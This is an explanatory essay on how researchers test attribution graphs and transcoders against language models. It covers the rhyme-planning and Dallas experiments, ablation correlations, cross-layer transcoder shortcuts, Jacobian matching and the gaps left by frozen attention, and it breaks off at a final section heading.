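In the rhyme experiment, Haiku wrote a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it" and whose second ends in "rabbit". In the attribution graph, "rabbit" traced back to features that were active on the line break, before the second line had begun. Features for the sound of "it" promoted features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit", and these in turn promoted the final word. Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to wait until the end of the line to choose a word that rhymed and made sense.

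To test this, the researchers suppressed the two candidates and activated a "green" feature from another poem, at each token position in turn. The intervention affected the final word only at the line break, where the plan appeared in the graph. This is a useful control because a strong enough push towards "green" might have changed the ending at any position.

The planned word also influenced the words leading up to it. In a second graph, the "rabbit" features supported the word "like" through features for comparisons. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model chose a transition that suited "habit". When they had it rewrite the whole line, sampling 500 times for each intervention, it restructured the sentence to reach the new ending.

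They then injected "rabbit" and "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases, or 35 out of 50 if they tried each word once in each poem. After a first line about moonlight, for example, the model ended the next line with "the meadow's verdant green" instead of "night". One of the published lines for the "rabbit" injection ends in "hare", so the feature seems to represent some of the word's meaning as well as its spelling.

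The 70% measures how often an inserted plan takes effect, not how often the model plans without intervention. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model does not always plan, or the transcoder lacks features for some planned words.

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the Dallas and rhyme studies are among these successes. As a precaution, they labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects of interventions, and they tried to choose which cases to study before running the interventions. The published cases were therefore selected for having readable graphs, but probably not because the interventions worked.

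### Tests across many features

Ameisen and colleagues also ran broader tests that did not depend on choosing an interesting example. On a sample of 20 prompts, they ablated every feature in turn and measured how much the model's next-token predictions changed. A feature's influence on the output, calculated from all paths in the graph, predicted this change better than its direct edge to the output did, and the direct edge predicted it better than the feature's activation. The comparison with activation is useful because researchers can measure activations without a graph.

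They then ablated features and recorded how much each ablation changed the activation of every later feature, as a fraction of its original value. These changes had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the influence scores between the same pairs of features.

A Spearman correlation compares two rankings. It is 1 if the pairs with greater influence always show greater effects, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Suppose a graph assigns three pairs influences of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and ablation changes their targets by 9%, 4% and 2%. The correlation is 1, and it would still be 1 if the changes were 90%, 40% and 20%. A correlation of 0.72 therefore means that the graphs rank effects fairly well, but it doesn't measure whether they predict the size of those effects. It also doesn't measure whether they predict if an effect is positive or negative, because influence scores have no sign and the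 researchers used the absolute value of each change.

Squaring 0.72 gives 0.52, so the graphs account for about half of the variation in the ranks. Ameisen and colleagues published scatter plots for three prompts, and few pairs in them combine high influence with no effect, or low influence with a large effect. Some disagreement would be unsurprising even with a good graph, for instance because previously inactive parts of the model might compensate for the missing feature.

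Their third test compared the two models' internal activity directly. They made the same change at one token position in the local replacement model and in the original, with attention frozen in both. At each later layer they subtracted the normal activity from the altered activity, which gave one vector of changes for each model. Write u for the change in the original and v for the change in the replacement. The researchers compared them with two measures:

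cosine similarity = u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

normalised error = ‖u − v‖² / ‖u‖²

Cosine similarity measures whether the changes point in the same direction, whatever their size. It is 1 for identical directions and close to 0 for two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions. The normalised error, in its usual form, also depends on size. It is 0 for a perfect prediction and 1 for a prediction of no change.

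One layer after the intervention, the cosine similarity was about 0.8 and the normalised error about 0.4. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.8 have an error of 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4, so on average the replacement's response was roughly the right size but pointed about 37 degrees away from the original's. For the small 18-layer model, the similarity after one layer ranged from about 0.6 to 0.8, so 0.8 is towards the favourable end.

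These results depend somewhat on the type of change. The researchers added random directions, added features' encoder vectors, and altered features in earlier layers. They regard altering earlier features as the most realistic, because the model may barely use a random direction, and the replacement model is especially sensitive to changes along an encoder vector.

The discrepancies grew over later layers. Errors in direction increased gradually, but errors in size could become catastrophic and were worse in larger transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation is the cause, because it prevents the local replacement model from dampening large changes as the original model does. Per-layer transcoders did not solve the problem. They had about the same cosine similarities and smaller errors one layer later, but errors then built up slightly faster in the largest ones.

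The broad tests support graphs best over short distances, but readers usually want to trace an answer from the words of the prompt to the output, through most of the model's layers. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this decline with distance seems at odds with the success of their case studies. The reason may partly be that the case studies were much less demanding tests of the graph.

### Why direct edges pass almost automatically

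A graph for some prompt might contain a chain in which feature A excites feature B, B excites feature C, and C promotes a token. If researchers suppress A and B becomes less active, that is only weak evidence for the first link, because B would almost certainly have become less active even if the graph was wrong about the original model.

This is because they measure B's "activation" in the original model by applying B's encoder vector to the residual stream. The edge from A is the contribution of A's decoder vector to the resulting number. Suppressing A removes that same vector from the stream, so the number must fall by the amount of the edge unless other MLPs between A and B change their outputs enough to offset it. If B's layer is also the intervention layer, those MLPs cannot do this, and Ameisen and colleagues say that agreement is then guaranteed.

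The link from B to C is different because it depends on what an MLP in the original model does. Suppose B has a value of 4, of which 3 comes from A, and C has a value of 3, of which 2 comes from B. A has no direct edge to C. Each unit of B thus contributes 0.5 to C. If researchers remove A and both features stay above their thresholds, the outcomes are as follows.

| | Before | Graph's prediction | Original, if its MLP uses what B reads | Original, if its MLP ignores what B reads |
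|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of B | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Value of C | 3 | 1.5 | about 1.5 | 3 |

B falls to 1 in every case, so its fall is not evidence for the graph. C falls only if the original model's MLP reads roughly what B's encoder reads and writes roughly what B's decoder writes. If the transcoder reads a direction that the MLP doesn't use, C stays at 3. Only the effect on C can distinguish a cause in the original model from an association that the transcoder learned in training.

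The correlation of 0.72 covers both direct and indirect effects. For pairs of features joined by a direct edge, the way the graph is built partly guarantees a good match. A separate figure for pairs connected only through other features would be more informative, and it might well be lower.

Lindsey and colleagues make the same distinction in their study of Haiku. They say a prediction about effects beyond the intervention layer can fail because mechanisms missing from the graph overwhelm the effect, or because the indirect path does not exist in the original model. They therefore give the most weight to changes in the model's actual output.

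Even a change in the output is weak evidence when the feature sits just before the output. A late "say Austin" feature writes a vector that directly raises the score of "Austin", so removing the vector necessarily lowers that score. The Dallas and rhyme experiments are more convincing because the features they changed affected the output less directly. The "California" features had to affect the choice of capital through the model's later layers, and the "green" feature acted at the line break and changed a word that the model wrote several tokens later.

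### Groups, layers and strengths

Researchers have to make several choices when they design an intervention, and in the case studies each choice made a visible effect more likely.

The interventions usually change a whole supernode at once. Ameisen and colleagues think a single feature contributes only partly to a step in the mechanism. In the acronym example, the group that promotes an initial D contains six features, and the group that promotes an A in the second position contains only one. Suppressing the single A feature at the standard strength had little effect on the answer "DAG", and a clear effect required five times that strength. Changing whole groups makes sense if the claim is about a step such as "Texas", but it doesn't test claims about individual features in the graph.

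Constrained patching requires choosing a range of layers. A range that ends too early misses much of what a cross-layer feature writes, while one that ends too late fixes the outputs of the MLPs through which the feature has its effect. Ameisen and colleagues typically try many ranges and report the one with the largest effect. This shows that the feature can affect the answer for some range, but it overstates the typical effect. It would be fairer to compare this result with the largest effect found by trying just as many ranges when suppressing features that are unimportant in the graph.

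A stricter test is whether the effect varies with the layer as the graph predicts. In the acronym graph, the "Analytics" features act mainly through features in layer 13 and later. The effect of suppressing them should therefore level off as the intervention's range of layers approaches layer 13 and shrink as it extends further. A feature that affected the answer in another way need not follow this pattern.

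The strength of the intervention is harder to justify. Setting a feature to zero often changes the answer too little, so researchers set it to a negative multiple of its original value. Changing an activation from 5 to −5, for example, is twice as large a change as removing the feature. When researchers insert a feature that was not active on the prompt, they often use an activation well above its normal range. In the antonym experiment, Lindsey and colleagues had to insert the "synonym" features at six times their activation in the prompt they came from, although the answer began to change at about four times in all three languages.

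Ameisen and colleagues call their choice of intervention strength somewhat ad hoc. They suspect that the features play the roles shown in the graph, but that the interventions capture only part of each mechanism. Constrained patching, for example, leaves out whatever a feature writes after the intervention layer. If they are right, a stronger intervention makes up for the missing part.

A less favourable explanation is that the feature matters less than the graph implies. A transcoder feature's activation is never negative, so a value of −5 may put the original model into a state it never reaches on ordinary text. The model's response shows that it is sensitive to the feature's direction, but not that the feature's normal activity produced the original answer. Setting the feature to zero tests this better, and a paper that reports a success at −5 should also report a failure at zero.

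The researchers acknowledge these limits and call their validation "very coarse", partly because they mostly checked only whether effects went in the expected direction. Ideally, they write, they would be able to predict how changing any feature at any layer affects any other feature. They conclude that their descriptions of circuits may be accurate at a very coarse level, with substantial room for improvement. By that standard, the graph of two-step reasoning about Dallas has good support as a rough outline, but the individual edges beneath it have much less.

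### Later experiments by other groups

Researchers have since applied the method to other models, but not every later experiment tests a graph against the original model. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* describes a swap much like the one from Texas to California. The researchers gave the model a picture of Mars and the words "This is the planet", suppressed visual features for Mars, and activated features for Earth from another graph. Both the later features and the answer changed to match Earth. However, they ran all their interventions on the model with transcoders in place of its MLPs, and judged the results by inspection. The experiment confirms that the replacement model uses these features but can't show that the original does, although the paper says that its interventions prove the circuits causal.

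*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) presents a web tool that explains analyses of language model components to non-specialists. Eidt and Feldhus trained a cross-layer transcoder for OLMo-2, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, and tested it on example prompts about factual knowledge, code and literature. Ablating the features and paths their tool selected changed the probability of the output substantially more than ablating random ones. This result is encouraging, but random ablation is an easy baseline to beat because most features have little to do with any given answer. Ranking features by activation alone, as in the comparison by Ameisen and colleagues, would have been a harder baseline.

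The most thorough of these later tests is in *DifFRACT*, which applies the method to FLUX.1[schnell], a model that turns random noise into a picture in four steps. Its graphs explain the activity of one chosen feature instead of a whole picture. Across 30 such targets, the paper compares the graphs with the effects of ablating features in the original model. The Spearman correlation was 0.658 for smaller graphs and 0.691 for larger ones. These values are close to the 0.72 for language models, although *DifFRACT* studies a very different kind of network and uses per-layer transcoders. The paper notes that its main set of validation graphs comes from its own case studies and is not an independent sample.

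The graphs also indicated when an intervention should work. Features that respond to the prompt text dominated the graphs at the first step and had almost disappeared by the last. As expected, suppressing the "cat" features during the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2% of pictures, while suppressing them during the last two removed it from none of 36. Annotators labelled the pictures without knowing which intervention had produced them. Earlier research had already shown that the text matters mainly at the start, so the graphs only recovered a known fact here.

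One experiment in *DifFRACT* helps to test whether attribution graphs identify causes or only associations. The model tends to make certain objects red even when the prompt asks for another colour, as with "a white stop sign". To correct this, the researchers suppressed a feature for red together with three companion features. They chose the companions either from an attribution graph or by simpler rules, one of which picked the features most often active together with the red feature. Each method produced 240 pictures, which one annotator labelled blind.

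| Features suppressed | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| Red feature only | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Red feature and the three most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 0.4% |
| Red feature and the three most distinctive of the prompt | 23.3% | 75.8% |
| Red feature and the three most often active with it | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| Red feature and three from the graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

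Features chosen using the graph produced the right colour only slightly more often than features chosen by co-activation, and the difference was not statistically significant. The graph's features did less damage to the rest of the picture, but they still destroyed the object in all 30 attempts at "a blue strawberry on a white plate". The interventions were also very strong, setting each feature to −80 times its normal activation.

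On two other image models, features from the graph corrected wrong colours more often than features chosen by co-activation. They succeeded in 81.9% of cases on FLUX.1[dev], compared with 62.7% for co-activation, and in 65.7% on SD3.5-medium, compared with 41.4%. They also destroyed the object less often in both models. The researchers tested only cases where the unaltered model had painted the wrong colour, and a vision-language model judged the pictures in place of a human annotator.

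## How an accurate imitation can use a different mechanism

An attribution graph can mispredict the effect of an intervention because its transcoder reconstructs the MLPs' outputs badly. It can also do so when the reconstruction is excellent, because the transcoder may compute the same outputs in a different way. Training a larger transcoder on more text usually reduces reconstruction error, but it doesn't necessarily make the transcoder's method more like the model's.

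Reconstruction error is an average over a sample of text, and two functions can agree on every input in a sample but differ elsewhere. For example, x and x² are equal at 0 and 1 but at no other number. Ameisen and colleagues accept that a transcoder with no error on its training data could still have learned a different function from the model's. Interventions often push a model into states that ordinary text rarely produces, so they can reveal differences that reconstruction error doesn't capture. Even procedures that agree on all possible inputs can take different steps, just as one pupil may know 6 × 4 by heart and another may add 6 four times.

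Researchers hope to limit the divergence between a transcoder's mechanism and the model's by training on varied text and by making the transcoder reproduce the output of every MLP layer, not only the model's final answer. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) uses sorting programs to explain why matching every layer helps. A program can sort a list by repeatedly picking out the smallest remaining item, or by sorting each half and merging the halves. Either method works if only the sorted list matters, but a program that must also match another program's memory after every step has almost no choice of method. A transcoder is similarly constrained because it must match the model layer by layer, with only one nonlinear step for each layer.

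Within each layer, the transcoder can still combine the inputs differently from the MLP. A cross-layer transcoder can diverge further from the model's mechanism, because it can produce a layer's output from features it computed many layers earlier.

### Memorising what the model calculates

Olah built a very small example of divergence inside a layer. The model takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values, using two neurons for each entry:

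yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. For an entry of −0.7, the first neuron gives 0 and the second gives 0.7. Most entries in the training data were zero, and the others were random numbers between −1 and 1. Transcoders trained on these data recovered the model's own neurons almost exactly.

Olah then repeated one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), many times in the data. The model has no special treatment for p and simply calculates its absolute values. But when p made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned an extra feature that adds this to the output:

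p · ReLU(λ p·x − b)

Suppose λ is 1 and b is 2. For the input p, the product p·x is 3, so the feature has a value of 1 and writes (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), which is the correct answer. If only one or two of the first three entries are 1 and all the other entries are 0, p·x is at most 2 and the feature stays off. The feature has memorised a single input and its answer. Olah calls it a datapoint feature.

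The transcoder's ordinary features for the first three entries now have to stay off for p, or the output would be twice as large as it should be. Olah found that their directions had rotated, which keeps them off for p. For instance, a feature that computes ReLU(x₁ − 0.6x₂ − 0.6x₃) is off for p but gives the right answer for a positive x₁ whenever x₂ and x₃ are zero, as they usually are.

A transcoder learns datapoint features of this type only when an input p is repeated and the loss penalises active features. The model's own method uses three active features for p, while the memorised answer uses one, so memorising p reduces the penalty. This reduction hardly affects the total loss if p is rare, and it is small if the penalty is weak. When Olah varied the frequency of p and the strength of the penalty, the product of the two determined how much the transcoder memorised.

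The text used to train transcoders also contains many repeated passages, such as software licences and website boilerplate. A language model may have memorised some of them, in which case a transcoder feature for the whole passage would describe the model correctly. But a transcoder can learn such a feature whether or not the model has one.

### Comparing responses as well as outputs

The model and the memorising transcoder give the same output for p but respond differently to a small change in the input. If x₁ rises from 1 to 1.1, the first three entries of the model's output become (1.1, 1, 1). In the transcoder, p·x rises to 3.1, so the datapoint feature has a value of 1.1 and writes (1.1, 1.1, 1.1). An attribution graph for this input would show each of the three outputs depending on all three inputs, although in the model each output depends only on the corresponding input.

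A layer's Jacobian is the table of all such responses. The number in row i and column j is the change in output i for each unit of change in input j. Near p, the part of the model's Jacobian for the first three entries has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, while the transcoder's consists of nine ones. Olah therefore proposed Jacobian matching, which adds a penalty for the difference to the training loss:

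‖J(MLP) − J(transcoder)‖²

This is the sum of the squared differences between the two tables. Six numbers differ by 1 in this example, so the penalty is 6. Computing whole Jacobians for a language model would cost far too much, but a cheaper quantity has the same average value:

K · ‖J(MLP) v − J(transcoder) v‖²

Here v is a random direction, K is a constant, and J v is the layer's response to a small push along v. Training therefore compares the two layers' responses to random pushes. Adding this penalty removed the datapoint feature, but the ordinary features for the three entries stayed slightly rotated.

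Olah presents these results as preliminary and describes two limits of the method. One is that a transcoder could improve its score without becoming more faithful, by giving a feature large weights and a strongly negative bias. The feature would respond steeply to changes in its input but be barely active, so it would alter the Jacobian while adding little to the sparsity penalty.

Matching the Jacobian perfectly may also be undesirable. If a model spreads one concept over ten neurons that also help to represent other concepts, the Jacobian will contain one large component for the active concept and nine small ones for the neurons' other roles. Olah regards the small components as a by-product of superposition that a transcoder need not copy. The aim is then to match the Jacobian better but not exactly, and nobody knows in advance how close the match should be.

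### How far trained transcoders diverge

To check a transcoder against a known answer, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a small language model with unusually sparse MLPs on children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, of which at most eight are active at any token, so its output is the sum of a few known vectors. They then trained a transcoder on one of these MLPs, with as many features as the MLP had neurons and the same limit on how many could be active, so it could in principle have copied the MLP exactly.

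The transcoder's reconstruction error was only 1%. But when the researchers paired each neuron's output vector with the closest decoder vector in the transcoder, the average cosine similarity was 0.709, an angle of about 45 degrees. This average weights every neuron equally, so rarely active neurons may have lowered it while adding almost nothing to the error. Even so, the transcoder fit the layer's output almost perfectly without recovering a large part of the layer's structure. A sparse autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct the MLP's output from that same output, did worse, with an error of 3.8% and a similarity of 0.465. Learning to predict a layer's output from its input apparently constrains a dictionary more than learning to reconstruct the output from itself.

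For larger models, researchers can at least compare Jacobians. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) did this for per-layer transcoders on Gemma 3 models. In the 4-billion-parameter version, the cosine similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's was about 0.3. Nearly all of the agreement came from "neuron features", whose encoder and decoder vectors both closely match those of a single MLP neuron. Neuron features alone also scored about 0.3, and all the other features together scored about 0.05.

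A transcoder with 50 active features can respond to changes in at most 50 independent directions, while the MLP can respond in many more, so 0.3 should be compared with the best score so few units can reach rather than with 1. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore also tested the MLP itself with only its most active neurons left on, using as many neurons as the transcoder had active features. In the later layers, this scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoders and came most of the way to the best possible score for that number of units.

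Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values. When each transcoder had a million features, only about 22,000 had a close match in the other transcoder, and nearly half of those were neuron features. If a feature appears in one training run and not in the next, it is harder to believe that the model itself uses it.

Some of the other features may still reflect the model's own computation, because a Jacobian describes only responses to very small changes, and Shabalin and Piotrowski did not test larger interventions. They also found features that combine neurons sensibly. When Gemma translates the Russian word for "red", it activates three neurons in one layer that each respond to several unrelated things. Transcoder features that mix two to four neurons respond more specifically to "red". Such features don't match any single neuron,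 but they may describe the model's computation better than a single neuron does.

Lindsey, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, found more direct evidence that a more accurate imitation can be less faithful. In the 18-layer model from *Circuit Tracing*, larger transcoders tended to have lower Jacobian similarity to the MLP, even though larger transcoders generally reconstruct its outputs better.

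The narrow features for addition, such as "6 + 9", form a kind of lookup table and may be a real example of an accurate imitation that uses a different method from the model's. Lindsey and colleagues point to other research suggesting that language models arrange numbers geometrically, so a few simple transformations can do the arithmetic. They think the lookup-table description is accurate in a sense, but that it misses important structure and uses far more parts than the model needs.

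### A two-step calculation in one step

A cross-layer transcoder can also diverge by leaving out a whole step. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, demonstrate this with a two-layer network whose weights they set by hand. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 for true or −1 for false. XOR means that exactly one of the two is true. The first layer has four neurons:

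e = ReLU(a − b − 1)
f = ReLU(b − a − 1)
g = ReLU(c − d − 1)
h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second layer has one neuron, which combines them:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

For the input a = 1, b = −1, c = −1, d = 1, e = ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1, and h is also 1 by the same calculation. The other two neurons receive −3 and output 0. The second layer computes i = ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1, so the expression is true. If d were −1 instead, h would be 0 and i would be ReLU(1 − 1) = 0.

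Lange and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder and a per-layer one on all 16 possible inputs. Both reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly. The per-layer transcoder kept the two steps, and its active second-layer features took input only from e, f, g and h. Under enough sparsity pressure, the cross-layer transcoder had no active features in the second layer. It replaced the calculation with a lookup table of eight first-layer features, four of which each detect one of the four inputs for which the whole expression is true.

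For the input traced above, one such feature reads a, b, c and d directly. One of its decoder vectors sets e and h to 1 in the first layer's output, and another sets i to 1 in the second layer's output. The attribution graph would therefore run straight from the inputs to the answer. It would suggest that e and h play no part in producing i, but the network is designed so that they do.

We can expose the difference by erasing e and h after the first layer has written them and before the second layer reads them.

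| | i before the intervention | i after erasing e and h |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 1 | 0 |
| Per-layer transcoder | 1 | 0 |
| Cross-layer transcoder | 1 | 1 |

Requiring the cross-layer transcoder to match every layer's output did not prevent this, because it could meet that requirement regardless of where each output came from. Some researchers care about unfaithfulness only if it leads to wrong predictions in new situations. The intervention on e and h is a new situation, and the transcoder predicts its result incorrectly.

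### Why shortcuts are cheap

The sparsity penalty depends on the length of the vector formed by concatenating a feature's decoder vectors. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of N layers, the concatenated vector has length √N, which is 3 for nine layers. Nine separate features with one such decoder each would have a total length of 9. When activations are small, the penalty grows roughly in proportion to length, so one feature with nine decoders is penalized about a third as much as nine separate features.

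The reduction in the penalty is larger for stronger activations, because the tanh function in the penalty levels off at 1. If the activation multiplied by the constant c is 1, nine separate features have a total penalty of 9 × tanh(1), or about 6.9, while the single feature has a penalty of tanh(3), which is just under 1. Once a feature is active, writing to further layers adds almost nothing to the penalty.

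A lookup table also has a lower penalty than its total number of features suggests, because the penalty depends roughly on how many are active at once. For the traced input in the XOR network, the original method uses three active neurons and the lookup table uses one feature.

This advantage has limits, because lookup tables grow quickly. If the network had to check 20 XOR pairs instead of two, it could still do so with 41 neurons, but a lookup table would have to cover the 2²⁰ (about a million) combinations of inputs that make the expression true. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that their network is tiny and that lookup tables may be impractical in real models, which would push transcoders back towards intermediate steps. But a transcoder can reduce its loss by memorising only the common combinations, and that would be enough to produce misleading graphs for familiar text.

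### Signs of shortcuts in language models

If cross-layer transcoders take shortcuts in real models, their early layers should do an unusually large share of the computation. Lange and colleagues trained both types of transcoder on GPT-2 small. The first layer of the cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while the per-layer transcoder had a similar number in every layer. The researchers trained all the layers together in both, so the unevenness probably comes from the cross-layer design rather than from GPT-2's activity.

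They also computed attribution graphs for Gemma-2-2b with existing per-layer and cross-layer transcoders, using memorised passages, prompts they wrote themselves, and ordinary sentences from the internet. In the per-layer graphs, features at all depths contributed about equally to the model's top answer, whereas in the cross-layer graphs nearly all of the contribution came from the first two layers.

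These patterns fit the shortcut explanation, but they would also appear if the transcoder were working as intended. Researchers introduced cross-layer features because models often strengthen the same piece of information over several layers. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features in a per-layer graph, which the cross-layer transcoder merged into features at layer 1. Merging makes a graph easier to read, and the average path from prompt to answer in their example graphs fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3. Merging also prevents a single missing feature from breaking a long chain. Because the merged feature sits at the start of the chain, the graph shows an early layer doing work that the model spreads over several.

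The Copenhagen example also shows how merging could remove steps that the model really takes. In the per-layer graph, "Copenhagen" features activate a "Denmark" feature, and the two groups then strengthen each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph omits this loop. Ameisen and colleagues say that if the loop exists in the model, their cross-layer transcoder is unfaithful there.

Lange and colleagues suggest telling the two cases apart by comparing the directions that the layers write. If an early layer and a later layer write nearly unrelated directions, as with e and i in the XOR network, the later layer is computing something new. If both write the same direction, merging them is harmless. Breaking the connection between the layers gives a causal test, because it should destroy a two-step calculation but do much less harm to a repeated signal.

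Shabalin and Piotrowski studied two open cross-layer transcoders, one for Gemma-2-2b and one for Llama-3.2-1B. The more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any single neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. They think this suggests that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful, but they call the result preliminary. The evidence is also indirect, since a feature that correctly merges a signal from several layers might not resemble any single neuron.

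### Two accounts of how a model recalls a licence

The choice of transcoder can change a researcher's conclusion. The MIT licence, a short standard text attached to much free software, contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". Gemma-2-2b predicts "sell" after "and/or" with almost complete confidence. Lange and colleagues asked whether this prediction relies on general knowledge of English or on a memorised passage.

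In the per-layer graph, two groups of late features together produce the answer. One promotes all forms of "sell", such as "sold" and "selling". The other responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more verbs in the same form. Some connections run directly from words in the licence to the "sell" group, and these may carry the memorised part. On this interpretation, the model uses its ordinary grammar and adds a small correction for the exact wording.

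The cross-layer graph also has a feature for "sell" and another that is active at exactly the commas in this list of verbs. But both connect mainly to features in the first two layers, which either identify single tokens or are active almost everywhere. Lange and colleagues found no counterpart to the grammar features. If this graph is right, the model looks up the answer from the words of the licence without using general grammar.

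The researchers favour the per-layer account because the grammar features also work in other texts. The features were active in 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs, and in none of 20 control prompts. Pushing against the features changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling". In a licence they made up, the same intervention produced words such as "publishing" and "printing".

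The new prompts are good evidence that the features respond to a general pattern, although they missed nearly half the lists. The steering is less convincing, because both features the researchers steered are in the model's last four layers, where a change in the answer is weak evidence.

Lange and colleagues accept that the per-layer account may be the wrong one. Gemma may recite the licence from memory, in which case the cross-layer transcoder is right and the per-layer transcoder shows intermediate steps that Gemma doesn't take. The grammar features may also be missing for a simpler reason, such as a dictionary too small to include them. The two graphs can't both be complete accounts of how Gemma recalls the licence, so at least one is misleading here, and the graphs alone don't show which.

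### Changes to training

Lange and colleagues think the most promising remedy is to measure the length of each of a feature's decoder vectors separately and add the lengths together. Writing to nine layers would then count as a length of 9 instead of 3, the same as nine separate features. They had not tested this when they proposed it. One researcher who tried it while training cross-layer transcoders for Qwen-3 models saw little change in how active features were spread across the layers. The lengths of the decoder vectors also varied more, which made the constant inside the tanh function harder to set.

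That trial was informal, and an even spread of activity would not have proved that the missing steps had returned. The tanh function may explain the disappointing result. In the earlier example, the new rule raises the penalty for the single feature from tanh(3) to tanh(9), or from 0.995 to almost exactly 1. The penalty for nine separate features is still 6.9, so for strongly active features the new rule leaves nearly all of the incentive in place.

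A stricter option is to let each feature write only to nearby layers. In a model with 80 layers, a limit of five layers per feature would also reduce the compute needed for training, by cutting the number of decoder matrices from 3,240 to about 400. Transcoders could still take shortcuts within the five layers, and would split any signal that persists across more layers. Jacobian matching might also help. In the XOR network, the cross-layer transcoder's second-layer output doesn't respond at all to the second layer's input, unlike the original layer's output, and penalizing that mismatch would discourage the shortcut.

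*Sparsely connected cross layer transcoders* instead trained features to have few connections with one another. Many of the features and connections were interpretable, but the dictionary sometimes missed the direction that mattered for the computation because it had split one concept into several narrower features.

Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders with each feature's encoder initially set to the direction of one of the MLP's neurons, plus a little noise, instead of the usual random direction. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, this raised the share of features whose encoder resembled a neuron from 11% to 92%, with little loss in reconstruction accuracy. Some of this increase may only mean that the encoders stayed near their starting point, as many features did in ordinary training. The decoders are better evidence, because they started at zero and 93% of them still came to resemble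 a neuron, up from 12%. Shabalin and Piotrowski say it remains unclear whether the resulting transcoders represent the computation faithfully.

Lindsey and colleagues replaced the transcoder with a different design. Instead of features with fixed decoder vectors, it uses units that each apply a small linear transformation to the residual stream:

output = Σ φ(eₜ·x − bₜ) Uₜ Vₜ x

The first factor determines whether unit t is active, and the matrices Uₜ and Vₜ determine what it does with the input x. A single unit could therefore perform the same operation on many different inputs, while a transcoder might need a separate feature for each. In the 18-layer model, this design's Jacobian was substantially more similar to the MLP's than those of transcoders with the same number of active units, and the similarity was more stable as the dictionaries grew. Some advantage is unsurprising, because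 each unit can respond in many directions and a transcoder feature in only one.

The design also needed much less compute. On a middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the smallest version balanced accuracy and sparsity better than transcoders that took 1,024 times as much compute to train. However, the graphs were harder to work with. Researchers could usually understand when a unit was active, but many connections ran through units that responded to words such as "is", and it was often unclear what those units did to the information.

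## What the graph leaves out: attention, errors and silent features

Even if a transcoder copied every MLP's method exactly and every arrow in the attribution graph were correct, the graph could still miss the reason for the model's answer. The graph treats attention as fixed, shows only active features, and can't trace a cause further back where the transcoder reconstructs a layer badly.

The acronym example contains a small gap of this kind. To answer "DAG", the model must have taken into account that the N for "National" was already there. Yet the word "National" has minimal influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect the word matters mainly by changing where the model attends, which the graph doesn't record.

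### What attention moves, and why

Each attention head does two jobs. Its query-key (QK) circuit determines which earlier positions the head takes information from, and its output-value (OV) circuit determines what it copies from them and in what form. For the first job, the head computes a score for each earlier position:

score = x(q) · W x(k)

Here x(q) is the residual stream at the position that receives the information, x(k) is the stream at the earlier position, and W is a matrix of the head's weights. The score is high when the query computed from the later position matches the key computed from the earlier one. The head then turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. An attribution graph keeps these shares fixed, so its arrows include the effects of the OV circuits but not those of the QK circuits.

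Researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a short text that begins "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally" and breaks off in its second sentence, after another "Aunt". The model continued with "Sally". In the attribution graph, arrows run directly from "Sally" features on the earlier name to features that promote "Sally" and to the answer. These arrows may all be correct, but they show only that the name appeared earlier, as "visiting" and "loved" also did. They don't show how the model picked out "Sally", which is the interesting step. Research on small models had found an answer, called induction, in which certain attention heads attend to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current one. Here, "Sally" had followed "Aunt". Older methods could show this, so Ameisen and colleagues accept that their graph might count as "a kind of regression" in this case.

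The omission is more serious in a multiple-choice question. Researchers asked Haiku when World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, and it answered B. The graph traces the answer to a feature for tokens that follow "(B)" and to a direct path from the letter itself. It shows that the model copied "B" but not how it recognised 1945 as the right year. A model that always chose the middle option could have much the same graph. The researchers investigated further by hand and found three features that seem to mark correct answers, and interventions showed that these play a crucial role.

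Ameisen and colleagues report that this gap makes the graph essentially useless for many prompts, and that they concentrated on case studies where attention was not central. We therefore can't judge from the successes with Dallas and the rhyming couplet how graphs perform on prompts where attention is central. Constrained patching wouldn't reveal the gap, because it also holds attention patterns at their saved values.

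### Tracing attention back to features

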